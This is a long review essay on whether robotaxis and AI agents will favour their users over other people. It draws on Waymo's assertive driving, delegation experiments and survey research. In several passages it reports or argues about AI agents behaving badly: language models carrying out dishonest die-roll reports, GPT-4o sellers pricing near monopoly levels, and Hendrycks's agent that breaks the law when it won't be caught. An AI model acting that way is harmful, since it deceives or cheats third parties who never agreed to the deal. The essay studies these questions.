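
Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has changed how its cars drive. They used to wait for almost everyone. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes them changing lanes in a tunnel, making an illegal U-turn and setting off at a four-way stop before their turn. A pedestrian told Bindley that a car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. SFist (2025) had earlier reported that Waymo's cars were starting to roll before pedestrians had quite cleared the crossing.

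Waymo made the change deliberately. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at the company, told Bindley that it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic. He said that overly passive vehicles disrupt other road users. For example, a car stuck behind a parked delivery lorry holds up everyone behind it, so Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get past, as a human driver would.

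At least one rider, Jennifer Jeffries, approved. She had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymo cars and used to avoid them for trips downtown because they were not agile enough, but no longer does. This is the commercial pressure that Yoo and Slavkovik's model implied, in which a car that gives way to everyone slows its passengers down. Ludwick's explanation also leaves room for a less selfish motive, since drivers behind a hesitant robotaxi benefit when it moves, but the pedestrian on the crossing is worse off under either motive.

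An operator has stronger reasons than a private owner to protect people outside the car. A family that buys a heavy vehicle will probably never kill anyone with it, and could not pay the full cost if it did. A company running thousands of cars can expect its software to meet the same situation many times, and has enough money to be worth suing. Regulators can also restrict its whole fleet at once.

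But companies could also face pressure to favour their riders, because they need customers and riders may prefer a service that gets them there sooner or promises to put them first. Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist who has worked with Nissan and Waymo, asked whether robotaxis would serve passengers, operators or other road users. Sam Abuelsamid, a transport analyst, told Berk that companies could even have their cars favour others in the same fleet when a conflict arose. Such a car would serve its operator's interests, and the rider's preference for protection would not explain its behaviour.

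The argument's first two steps matter less for robotaxis than for private cars. Surveys of what people would buy cannot predict the crash rule when the buyer is a company. Riders' preferences could have the effect the argument predicts only if riders knew how the rules differed between services and cared enough to switch.

### What the crash records can show

Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver and had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes involving Tesla's much smaller robotaxi service in Austin between its launch in June 2025 and mid-January 2026, over an estimated 800,000 miles, or about one every 57,000 miles. The figures are not comparable, because Waymo's covers only serious crashes and Tesla's includes minor ones.

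Neither figure separates harm to occupants from harm to pedestrians, as a test for self-protection would need to. Suppose a fleet cut deaths by 95% among its passengers and by 60% among pedestrians. Its overall record would look excellent and everyone would be safer than before, but the software would have protected passengers more than pedestrians. A fleet that cut both by 85% might have a similar overall record.

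Company statistics also need independent checking. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA arguing, based on the Reuters investigation, that Tesla appeared to have promoted its supervised system with misleading and incomplete safety data. The letter concerned cars with a human driver, so it does not apply to Waymo's figure or the Austin count.

### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

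Several critics think the crash dilemmas behind this research are a distraction. The psychologist Julian De Freitas and his colleagues have argued that a car will hardly ever face a forced choice between lives, and would have difficulty detecting one or acting on it in time. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich would rather study mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, also philosophers, object that trolley cases treat outcomes as certain. Engineers often agree that the dilemmas are a distraction. Von Hugo expected them to be much rarer than people think, and put 99% of his team's work into preventing them.

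The robotaxi record is consistent with this but too short to confirm it. The earlier worked example implied 30 of the standard crashes a year in a country of 300 million people. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so that would be one such crash every 100 billion miles. Waymo would have to drive about a thousand times as far as it had by December 2025 to expect one. Even if the figure of 30 a year were correct, it would be unsurprising for Waymo to have had no such crash so far.

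One reply, on Rahwan's project page for the *Moral Machine*, is that even rare dilemmas matter because people may be uncomfortable with machines making life-and-death decisions. This argument about public trust could be right even if no car ever faces such a choice. It also means that a survey about ten pedestrians may reveal more about whether people will accept self-driving cars than about how those cars will behave.

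A stronger reply is Uhl's point that ordinary driving also distributes risk. In an invented example, a car overtaking a cyclist on a two-lane road can move half a metre towards the centre line, which lowers the cyclist's risk of death by 3 in a billion and raises its passengers' risk, from oncoming traffic, by 1 in a billion. A harm-minimising car would move over and a self-protective one would not. If cars overtook cyclists 10 billion times a year, then compared with harm-minimising cars, self-protective ones would save 10 passengers and kill 30 more cyclists each year. The software would therefore determine who died, even though no car ever faced a choice between two lives.

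Shalev-Shwartz told Berk that the trade-off between speed and safety affects 99% of the moral questions about autonomous vehicles. *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), from the insurer-funded safety institute IIHS, reports that 11,288 people died in speed-related crashes in the United States in 2024, 29% of all road deaths. In the worked example, a country of self-protective cars and one of harm-minimising cars differed by about 270 deaths a year. Even allowing for the many speeding drivers who kill only themselves, how fast automated cars travel will probably matter far more than their crash rule.

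This reply preserves the ethical problem, but the problem no longer involves the preference that the wider argument needs. Slower driving usually protects both the passenger and the pedestrian, and the passenger loses time, so the choice between speed profiles is a poor test of whether people would sacrifice strangers to save themselves. Lane position and the gap left around a cyclist are better tests because the passenger's safety can conflict with other people's, but neither Tesla's profiles nor Waymo's app lets customers choose them. Riders notice when a car hesitates at a crossing but are unlikely to notice an extra half metre of room for a cyclist, so competition for riders will probably affect hesitation first.

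## Experiments in which people let a machine act for them

Respondents in the car surveys imagined both the purchase and the crash. In most experiments on delegating to machines, the machine's actions determine how much money the participant earns and affect what other participants earn. These experiments address three questions: how people instruct a machine that must act for them, whether they would let a machine act for them if they had the choice, and which disposition they pick when several machines are on offer. Most address the first question, but the wider argument depends mainly on the third, because choosing between a harm-minimising car and a self-protective one is a choice of disposition.

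### Programming a car in advance

In 2019 Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch published five experiments, with 1,225 participants in all, about a much milder conflict than a fatal crash. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first, in which 96 Americans each played ten rounds with three other people. In every round, the participant's simulated car stopped, and all four players chose at the same time, without communicating, whether to turn on the air conditioning. Half of the participants decided at each stop, and the other half programmed the decision into a self-driving car beforehand.

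Choosing whether to turn on the air conditioning is a social dilemma. In an example with invented payoffs, air conditioning gives its user 3 points, and its effect on the environment takes 1 point from each of the four players, including the user. Turning it on therefore gains that person 2 points whatever the others do. If all four turn it on, each gains 3 points and loses 4, so they all end up worse off than if nobody had.

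Participants who programmed their cars left the air conditioning off significantly more often than those who decided at each stop, regardless of how selfish they rated themselves. The result surprised the researchers. In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch says that earlier work on human intermediaries had led them to expect people to become more selfish when a machine represented them.

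The researchers propose that programming increases cooperation by making selfish short-term rewards less salient. A driver in a hot, stationary car thinks about getting cool, but someone who sets a policy for ten stops is more likely to think about the total effect. Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that the second experiment supported this explanation. In the third, programming still increased cooperation when participants could reprogram their cars during the game, so the effect does not depend on people being locked into their choices. In the fourth, participants adjusted their programs to how others behaved, and the fifth reproduced the effect in an abstract game with no cars.

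These results are compatible with the 2016 surveys. De Melo and his co-authors compared deciding in advance with deciding in the moment, but car buyers and the survey respondents all decide in advance. The explanation implies that a buyer will be more considerate than a driver in an emergency, but that buyer could still want a self-protective car. The harm also differs, because a driver who leaves the air conditioning on suffers some of the environmental harm, whereas the passenger of a self-protective car suffers none of the harm to the pedestrians.

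The machine itself may also matter little. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes related work in which de Melo's team found that people acted more fairly through a machine. The team got the same result when it asked people to state beforehand what they would do in every possible situation, without telling them they were programming anything.

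People have also made fairer choices through software when bargaining. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People’s Interests Are Represented*, report four studies using negotiations and the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. But Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite three studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are when bargaining directly. So instructions given in advance are not always more generous, even in bargaining.

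Partial automation can also make drivers less cooperative. Shirado (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, studied pairs of people who remotely drove robotic vehicles towards each other, where one had to give way to avoid a collision. The pairs met repeatedly and could share the benefits by taking turns giving way. Automatic braking made people more willing to give way, but automatic steering prevented turn-taking from developing. A driver whose car will swerve by itself has less need to reach an understanding with the other driver. Unlike de Melo's participants, these drivers did not write the machine's policy, which may explain why the technology did not prompt them to think about the common good.

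### Contributing to a shared target

Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a game called the collective-risk dilemma. Six people each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, each person pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account. If the account reaches 120 units by the end, everyone keeps whatever they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses the rest of their money.

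The participants, mostly students in Brussels, played in one of four ways. Some made their own decisions in every round. Some chose one of five ready-made software agents to play for them, and others configured their own agent. Participants who used an agent could not intervene once the game began. In the remaining groups, three people played alongside three agents that earlier participants had configured.

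| How the group played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People playing directly | 12 | 67% |
| Ready-made agents | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that participants configured | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that delegation increases cooperation and group success, but their samples are too small to establish the increase in success. Across both kinds of delegation, 20 of 23 groups reached the target, compared with 8 of the 12 that played directly. If delegating made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least this large about one time in six. The groups that played directly also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to play directly or to delegate.

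Of the 48 participants who configured an agent, 31% had it contribute 2 units in every round, which is exactly a fair share. Another 41% had it compensate in some way, giving more when others had given little. Only 8% programmed an agent that never contributed.

The rules give even selfish people a reason to contribute, so contributing is not necessarily a sign of generosity. Suppose the other five members will pay in 100 units between them. A player who pays the missing 20 keeps the other 20 for certain, while one who pays nothing has a 10% chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average. A purely self-interested player who expects the group to come close to the target should therefore pay. The owner of a self-protective car has no such selfish reason to be considerate.

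In 2025, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues published a larger version, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, with 460 people in 115 groups of four. Each member started with £4 in an experimental currency, and each group needed to collect half of its total money. A group that failed had a 50% risk of losing everything. At that level of risk, a player whose fair share would complete the target does equally well on average by paying it or paying nothing, so self-interest no longer favours contributing.

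Participants who delegated had to program their own agent. They specified how much it would contribute based on the other members' average contribution in the previous round, and could set a point at which it switched to a different strategy. Some groups could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 units per round, while others could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4.

With three options, groups that delegated contributed significantly more than groups that played directly. The delegating groups contributed an average of 92 units in the first game, although the target was 80. With five options, the amounts did not differ significantly. Delegates contributed in more rounds, whichever options were available.

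Only 42 of the 71 delegating groups reached the target in the first game, compared with 37 of the 44 that played directly. The difference was clear with five options, when 91% of the direct groups succeeded but only about half of the delegating groups did. People who played for themselves could watch the account and adjust their payments, but an agent kept to its program even if that left the group slightly short. Tom Lenaerts, who led the research, told his university, VUB, that delegating works only if people keep thinking about how they configure the machine.

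People may also have contributed some of the extra because they couldn't adjust. An agent that leaves the group one unit short puts everyone's remaining money at risk, so a cautious person might program it to pay a little too much. The average overpayment of 12 units, which cost each member about 30p, could be insurance against a shortfall rather than concern for the group.

The researchers then had the same groups play an unannounced second game. People who had delegated in a failed group increased their contributions, whereas groups that had failed while playing directly tended to contribute less than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that delegators may have been less inclined to punish one another because they had seen how the others programmed their agents and could tell that a low contributor had not necessarily intended to give little. Only seven of the direct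 groups had failed, so the comparison between the two kinds of failed group is weak.

The poor success of programmed agents conflicts with a theoretical prediction from the same team. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) simulated a population in which people who delegate can make a mistake only before the game, while those who play directly can make one in any round. Programming an agent led to more success than playing directly when the chance of a mistake was below about 16%, and choosing a ready-made agent did so when it was below about 45%. The simulated players followed a fixed strategy apart from their mistakes, whereas real players can notice that the group is falling behind and change their strategy. The experiment does not refute the model, since it also had smaller groups and a lower risk,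 but it shows that being able to adapt can matter more than carrying out a strategy without mistakes.

### Cheating through a vague goal

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues found that people could behave less honestly when they delegated a task to a machine. The team included Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, who had also worked on the 2016 surveys. In the experiments, published in *Nature* in 2025, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the numbers themselves.

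Other participants had a machine report for them. Some gave it explicit rules for which number to report for each roll, and about three-quarters of them stayed honest. Others chose examples for the machine to learn from, and cheated more. The least honest group set a dial between maximising accuracy and maximising profit, and only about 15% chose full accuracy. The pattern was similar whether people had to delegate or could choose to.

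The dial let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. They could turn it towards profit and leave the details to the machine, whereas writing a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6" requires acknowledging the cheating. Gill's finding that people tend to blame the self-driving car for harm to a pedestrian suggests that the car similarly distances its user from the act.

This helps reconcile the experiments. Terrucha's participants had to say what their agent would do in each situation, and de Melo's programmed a particular action, so neither group could ask for a selfish result without specifying selfish behaviour. But the interface cannot account for the whole difference, because honesty also fell when Köbis's participants wrote explicit rules. The tasks also differ in who can lose money. A false report about a die takes money from the researchers, while an agent that withholds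 contributions puts both its user's money and the other players' money at risk.

The result suggests that demand for self-protective cars may depend on how owners express that preference. Respondents in 2016 read that a car would kill ten people to save them, which is more like an explicit rule. Contissa and colleagues' dial, which runs from altruistic to egoistic, is more like the profit dial. A driver might turn it partly towards egoism without endorsing the deaths that could follow. The die experiments make this plausible, but cheating for small sums is very different from setting a car's priorities.

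Instructions in ordinary language can leave just as much unsaid. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o set prices as competing sellers. The average price was 1.84 when the instructions emphasized long-run profit, close to the monopoly price of 1.93. It fell to 1.53 when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. Each instruction was tested in only three runs. Still, an owner who gave the first instruction would have asked only for profit, without mentioning the higher prices that customers would pay.

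Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for language models and for human delegates. People did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the models were much more likely than the humans to carry out a fully dishonest request. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. How selfishly a delegate behaves therefore depends partly on what its user wants and partly on what it will refuse to do.

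Terrucha and Köbis have since preregistered a series of experiments on delegation with 3,200 planned participants. No results appear to be available yet. A sample of that size should avoid the main weakness of the first collective-risk experiment, in which one comparison included only eight groups.

### Whether people want to delegate

In the collective-risk experiments, people could not choose whether to delegate. When Fernández Domingos and colleagues asked those who had used an agent what they would do next time, most said they would rather play for themselves, even though most of their groups had succeeded. People who had configured their own agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked a ready-made one. The simulation by Terrucha's team had predicted that ready-made agents would attract more people, because they leave less room for error. Real people evidently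 value being in control, but the simulated players gained nothing from it.

Many participants also underestimated how much the agents contributed. In groups that mixed people and agents, 80% of participants whose group failed thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. In successful groups, 48% thought so, although the agents had contributed about 8% more. If people assume that machines are selfish, some may refuse to delegate out of distrust, regardless of how the machines actually behave.

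Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, found a similar reluctance with language models. They had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips whose values only they knew. Players took turns offering trades, which the other two could accept or decline, and earned whatever they gained above the initial value of their chips.

In each game, players had an Advisor that suggested offers, a Coach that commented on offers they had drafted, or a Delegate that acted by itself. They could ignore the help on any turn. Afterwards, 44% preferred the Advisor and only 19% the Delegate. Yet the group's total gains rose significantly only when the Delegate was available. With the Advisor and the Coach, people often changed or overrode the model's proposals and went back to the kinds of trade people make without help.

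The Delegate also raised non-users' gains by 21.6%. Both sides must consent to a trade, so an agent can profit only by proposing something that another player wants. Pedestrians don't consent to a car's crash rule, so there is no reason to expect a passenger's delegate to benefit them in the same way.

All three forms of help used the same underlying model, so participants were choosing how much control to give up. Their dislike of the Delegate doesn't show whether they would have preferred a more selfish one. It does suggest that a considerate self-driving car could sell badly simply because people want to make the decisions themselves, and a self-protective car would face the same resistance.

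### Choosing a delegate's disposition

Of the experiments with machines, only the 2022 study let people choose among ready-made agents with different dispositions. Each of 90 participants had to choose one of five agents. Three contributed a fixed amount each round (0, 2 or 4 units). A "compensator" contributed when the others had given no more than their fair share in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" agent contributed when they had given at least that much. Participants saw the agents identified only by letters, and the instructions did not describe any agent as fair or selfish, which reduced the temptation to pick one that sounded virtuous.

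Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that more people picked the reciprocal agent or the one that always paid the maximum than a mathematical model predicted, and fewer picked the agent that paid nothing. They conclude that people prefer delegates that benefit the group. This is the best direct evidence against the claim that people choose selfish machines, but it comes from a single experiment in which a selfish delegate could cost its own user money.

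Experiments with human delegates suggest the opposite. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber used a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. When people could choose someone else to decide for them, they tended to pick whoever would give the least, and recipients received less than when people decided for themselves. Glynis Gawn and Robert Innes also found that the option to delegate reduced generosity, because some people who would have been generous if they had decided themselves used the delegate to avoid feeling responsible.

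The dictator game is closer to the car dilemma than the collective-risk game is. Its recipient, like a pedestrian, bears the consequences of a choice they cannot influence, and a selfish delegate benefits the person who picked it without risking a shared loss. But the delegates in the dictator game were people, and users may find it harder to blame a machine whose behaviour they have read about in advance. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would offer participants several AI agents that vary in how generously they treat a powerless third party, and pay everyone according to the chosen agent's decisions.

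The possibility of punishment may also change which delegates people want. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher found that when recipients could punish, people delegated more often because the delegate took much of the punishment. Delegates responded by choosing more fairly, and delegation led to fair outcomes about as often as direct choice did. Punishment can't deter software, and Terrucha and colleagues cite evidence that people escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. The threat of punishment might therefore do less to prevent unfair choices when the delegate is a machine, unless the law held the user or the manufacturer responsible.

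Even when people can choose freely, they may not pick the agent that represents them best. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose a lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them. They gave one agent the instructions and another the record of past choices, with both agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Participants earned $12 on average, including a bonus that could depend on an agent's decisions.

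The agent given past choices matched 74% of the participant's later decisions, and the one given written instructions matched 71%. With only two past choices, an agent was as accurate as the one with instructions. When participants had to pick one of the two agents, they chose the more accurate one no more often than chance. The lotteries affected nobody else, so the experiment does not show whether people want selfish agents. It suggests that sales of AI agents would be an unreliable guide to their users' preferences, since people can misjudge which agent will do what they want.

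### Language models answering the 2016 survey

Besides the pricing experiment, Lu and colleagues put questions from two of the 2016 car surveys to GPT-4o and to two versions they had trained further on economic games, one to maximise its own payoff and the other to balance its payoff against the principle of acting as one would want everyone to act. The researchers asked each model to imagine riding with a family member or a co-worker, and ran 200 separate sessions with each. The table gives the average likelihood of buying each car, from 0 to 100.

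| Car and companion | Human respondents | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-minimising, family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Self-protective, family member | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Harm-minimising, co-worker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Self-protective, co-worker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

None of the models preferred the self-protective car. Lu and colleagues read the human ratings for the harm-minimising car from a chart in the 2016 paper, so those figures are approximate. If they are right, people preferred the self-protective car by about 19 points with a family member aboard but only about 5 with a co-worker, another sign that concern for relatives accounts for much of the preference.

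The self-interested version gave the harm-minimising car an average of 20 when a relative was aboard, with a standard deviation of 40. That is consistent with answers of 100 in a fifth of the sessions and 0 in the rest, so in most sessions it apparently would have bought neither car. Training a model to maximise its payoff in simple games did not produce anything like a parent's preference for protecting a child.

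These answers are not evidence about buyers, because a language model has no body or family to protect and does not pay for the car. The 200 sessions all come from one system, so they cannot show how opinion varies among people. GPT-4o's developers also trained it to be helpful and harmless, which may make it more likely to favour saving the greater number. The models often refused to answer until Lu and colleagues added an instruction explaining that the scenarios were hypothetical research. GPT-4o might also have learned about the 2016 surveys from its training data.

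The answers show what GPT-4o, a model from 2024, might recommend to someone who asked it which car to buy. It would favour the harm-minimising car even with a relative aboard, which is when human respondents most clearly preferred the self-protective car.

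## Whether the finding carries over from cars to AI agents

The argument for extending the car finding to AI agents is that users and companies face similar incentives. Suppose a user can choose between a ruthless agent, which does whatever helps its user even when others lose by it, and a considerate agent, which gives up some of those gains to spare other people a loss. With the ruthless agent, the user keeps all the gains while strangers take the losses. Since the user pays the company that supplies the agent and the strangers don't, the company has the same reason as a carmaker to build what its customers want.

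Agents may fit this argument better than cars do. In the earlier worked example, the self-protective crash rule was worth about $1 a year to the car's owner. An agent that gained its user an extra $4 on each of 250 purchases a year would be worth $1,000 over that year, and the user could see the money.

The surveys add to this argument only if the motives behind people's answers, as well as the incentives, carry over from cars to AI agents. Those answers depended heavily on how respondents pictured the crash and on whether a relative was in the car. Neither factor has an obvious counterpart when an agent negotiates the price of a sofa.

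### Published versions of the argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the most forceful version of this argument. He claims that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection: AI systems vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others. He then considers two companies that limit how their agents may pursue their goals. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The two agents will usually behave alike, but the second can also break the law when doing so is profitable and hard to detect. Hendrycks expects the second agent to do better because it has more options. He also expects companies and governments that want to beat their rivals to adopt such agents, and others to copy them.

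Competition could lead people to adopt ruthless agents even if nobody wants them. A manager who dislikes cheating, for example, might adopt one for fear of losing to a competitor. The car surveys measured personal preferences, so they lend this argument little support, and it could be right even if every survey had favoured the harm-minimising car.

Hendrycks also means something different by selfishness: AI behaviour that helps the system spread at the expense of humans, possibly including its owner. An agent that only appears useful might spread this way, whereas a self-protective car does protect its owner.

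Researchers in cooperative AI, who study how AI can help people and machines work together, make more cautious claims. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) groups self-driving vehicles with personal assistants as agents that will need to cooperate with others, but it doesn't claim that buyers will prefer uncooperative ones.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) comes closer to the wider argument. It warns that the selfish incentives behind many conflicts may also lead people to adopt AI to gain an advantage over competitors. In its example, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. However, it also describes how the choices of developers and regulators, as well as consumers, determine which AI systems survive, and it predicts that AI will help people resolve some conflicts.

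*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* focuses on the assistant's reasoning. An assistant aligned only with its user may see taking advantage of other people's cooperation as the rational choice. The paper compares this with software that buys up event tickets for resale. A law can settle some of these cases, such as whether to pay for goods in a shop. Others, such as whether to buy a ticket for a fireworks show visible from the street, depend on social norms that nobody could list in advance.

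All these authors argue from incentives, and their reasoning does not depend on any survey of what users want.

### Small gains instead of certain death

Respondents in the car surveys weighed their own death, or a relative's, against the deaths of strangers. An AI agent's user usually has only money or convenience at stake. This difference weakens the inference from cars to agents, because someone who would not die to save ten strangers might readily give up $5 to avoid cheating someone.

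Small stakes also make the harm easier to ignore, which strengthens the inference from cars to AI agents. Suppose a town has 20 restaurants and an assistant books a table at each for the same evening. Its user gets more choice, and few users would feel guilty because 19 restaurants each lose only one booking. But if 1,000 households did this, the restaurants would receive 20,000 bookings for 1,000 dinners. They would probably start demanding deposits, and everyone would be worse off.

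The restaurant example is the same kind of social dilemma as the one with cars. But it is more like buying a heavy vehicle than answering the surveys, because nobody tells the user about the harm. The gains also come often enough for users to notice which agent gets them more, whereas a car's crash rule would rarely protect them.

### Counterparties who can respond

A pedestrian cannot respond to a car's crash rule before the car hits them, but a seller dealing with a ruthless AI agent can walk away, warn other people or offer worse terms next time. The seller can also offer a considerate agent better terms. Hendrycks explains how such responses allow even selfish individuals to cooperate, because they may expect the other side to return a favour or may want a good reputation.

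He doubts that this would protect people from AI systems far more capable than any human, because people would have nothing to offer in return. That may be right about such systems acting for themselves, but it does not apply to an agent that needs a seller to accept its user's offer. The user still loses the deal if the seller refuses, so the seller's ability to respond weakens the inference from cars.

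An exception arises when the other side is likely to give way. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* uses the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Similarly, an assistant might book a sushi restaurant before a friend's assistant can suggest pizza. The paper warns that the assistants that commit fastest and hardest may do best for their users, but that the friend may come to trust the user less without realising that the assistant was responsible. A user who saw only the successful bookings would have reason to want such an assistant.

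One experiment suggests that competition does not always reduce cooperation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had populations of language models play a repeated social dilemma, in which each generation could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. Populations of OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those of Google's Gemini were often below 60%. These models are now old. Each population also consisted of a single model, so the results do not show what would happen if a ruthless model entered a cooperative population.

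Many of the people an agent harms will not be party to the deal it makes. When agents set prices for competing sellers, as in the earlier GPT-4o experiment, customers pay more without having negotiated with anyone. In the restaurant example, other diners can't refuse the assistant's bookings. These people are comparable to pedestrians, so the car finding is a better guide to harm to outsiders than to harm to the other party in a deal.

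People who do find out may blame the user. In a 2024 review, Bonnefon and colleagues report that when a partly automated car and its driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people typically put most of the blame on the driver. If people judge AI agents the same way, delegating to one would only partly shield a ruthless user from blame. The review also reports that people seem less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a person does, so some victims may be more forgiving of an agent.

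### Whether others know what an agent will do

A car's crash rule stays hidden, but an agent may deal with thousands of people, who can compare their experiences. If they learn that the agent is considerate, they may treat its user better. A harm-minimising car cannot bring its user this benefit, so the finding is weaker evidence about what people want from agents.

How far the finding carries over to AI agents depends on what other people can verify. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) points to the Agent2Agent Protocol, an emerging standard for communication between agents. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" with details such as its provider, version and capabilities, but the card does not certify any limits on how the agent will behave. Counterparties can sometimes also identify a model from its writing style. But two users can give the same model opposite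 instructions, so a counterparty who knows the model still can't tell how ruthless it will be.

A reputation for being considerate also carries a risk, because a ruthless counterparty can exploit it. Ao and Wu's model, explained below, shows how the benefit and the risk can balance.

### Settings that users can change every day

A car buyer might live for ten years with the crash rule they chose when they bought the car, but an agent's user can write new instructions for each task, telling it to be gentle with a neighbour and tough with a car dealer. This difference weakens step 3 of the wider argument, which predicts that considerate machines will disappear from the market. If one product can behave in both ways, considerate users can keep buying it even when most users are ruthless.

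However, daily settings make ruthless behaviour itself more likely. An instruction costs nothing, the other side does not see it, and the user can withdraw it the next day. Someone who would never buy a product advertised as ruthless may still type "get me the lowest price you can". In the die-rolling experiments described earlier, people cheated most when they could set a vague goal and leave the details to the machine. This behaviour would show up only in users' instructions and the agents' resulting actions, not in sales figures for agents.

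### Limits that developers set for all users

AI companies limit what users can change. Ao and Wu summarise the published rules of four developers as of November 2026. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, contains some rules that neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override, but lets them adjust other behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly sets "hard constraints" and lets businesses and users change other behaviour. Google lets developers adjust filters for categories such as harassment and dangerous content, but always blocks certain core harms. xAI emphasises user control more, within legal and safety limits.

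Each set of rules works like a mandatory setting that allows personal settings within its limits. Users cannot buy an agent that no company sells, so these limits make users' preferences weaker evidence of what agents will do. They are also evidence against the assumption that companies answer only to their customers. A company that sets the same limit for everyone will disappoint some customers, and presumably does so because of its own principles, the law or its reputation.

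A company's rule binds only its own customers, whereas the European regulation on automated cars covers every manufacturer that sells there. Users who dislike one company's limits can switch to another company, or download a model and modify it. Hendrycks expects some less responsible companies to gain an advantage by weakening their limits. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* proposes penalties to prevent this.

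Fixed limits on what an agent may do weaken the inference from cars to AI agents most where the harm would be catastrophic. A company can ban help with the gravest harms and still leave an agent free to book every table in town or bluff in a negotiation, so the limits weaken the inference least in everyday dealings, where users would most often benefit from a ruthless agent.

### A model of demand for an AI that can only cooperate

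Ao and Wu ask how long people would go on choosing an AI that cannot take advantage of others. Their model uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the values in their illustration, the payoffs to one person are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | *R* = 3 | *S* = 0 |
| **Person defects** | *T* = 5 | *P* = 1 |

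Defecting earns a person more whatever the other person does, but two cooperators earn 3 each while two defectors earn 1 each. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. The rest are "conditional cooperators", who place an extra value *b* = 3 on mutual cooperation, which makes it worth 6 to them. Nobody can see which type another person is.

A conditional cooperator who thinks the other person will cooperate with probability *q* expects 6*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) from defecting. Cooperating is worthwhile when *q* is at least one half. In general, the threshold is:

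(*P* − *S*) / (*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*)

Selfish people always defect, so if conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population, they expect too much defection to risk cooperating. Everyone then defects and earns 1, even though many people would have liked to cooperate.

Ao and Wu then let each person choose between two AI agents. One, which they call "moral AI", can only cooperate. The other leaves its user free to cooperate or defect. Each person sees which agent the other person has chosen before acting.

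The restriction is valuable because it makes a promise to cooperate believable. A conditional cooperator who meets a user of the restricted AI knows that the user will cooperate, and prefers to cooperate too because that gives a payoff of 6 instead of 5. The first person to adopt the restricted AI gains 5 when meeting a conditional cooperator, because both cooperate instead of both defecting, and loses 1 when meeting a selfish person, because the payoff falls from 1 to 0. If *x* is the share of conditional cooperators, adopting is worthwhile when 5*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, or when *x* is above one sixth. When *x* is between one sixth and one half, the restricted AI produces cooperation that would not otherwise happen.

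Selfish people never choose it in this version of the model, because the unrestricted AI lets them defect against those who do. Some conditional cooperators also keep the unrestricted AI, since they can still cooperate whenever they meet a user of the restricted one. Ao and Wu's formulas give the following results, with the extra value *b* left out of the payoffs:

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the restricted AI | Their average payoff | Average payoff to selfish people |
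|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
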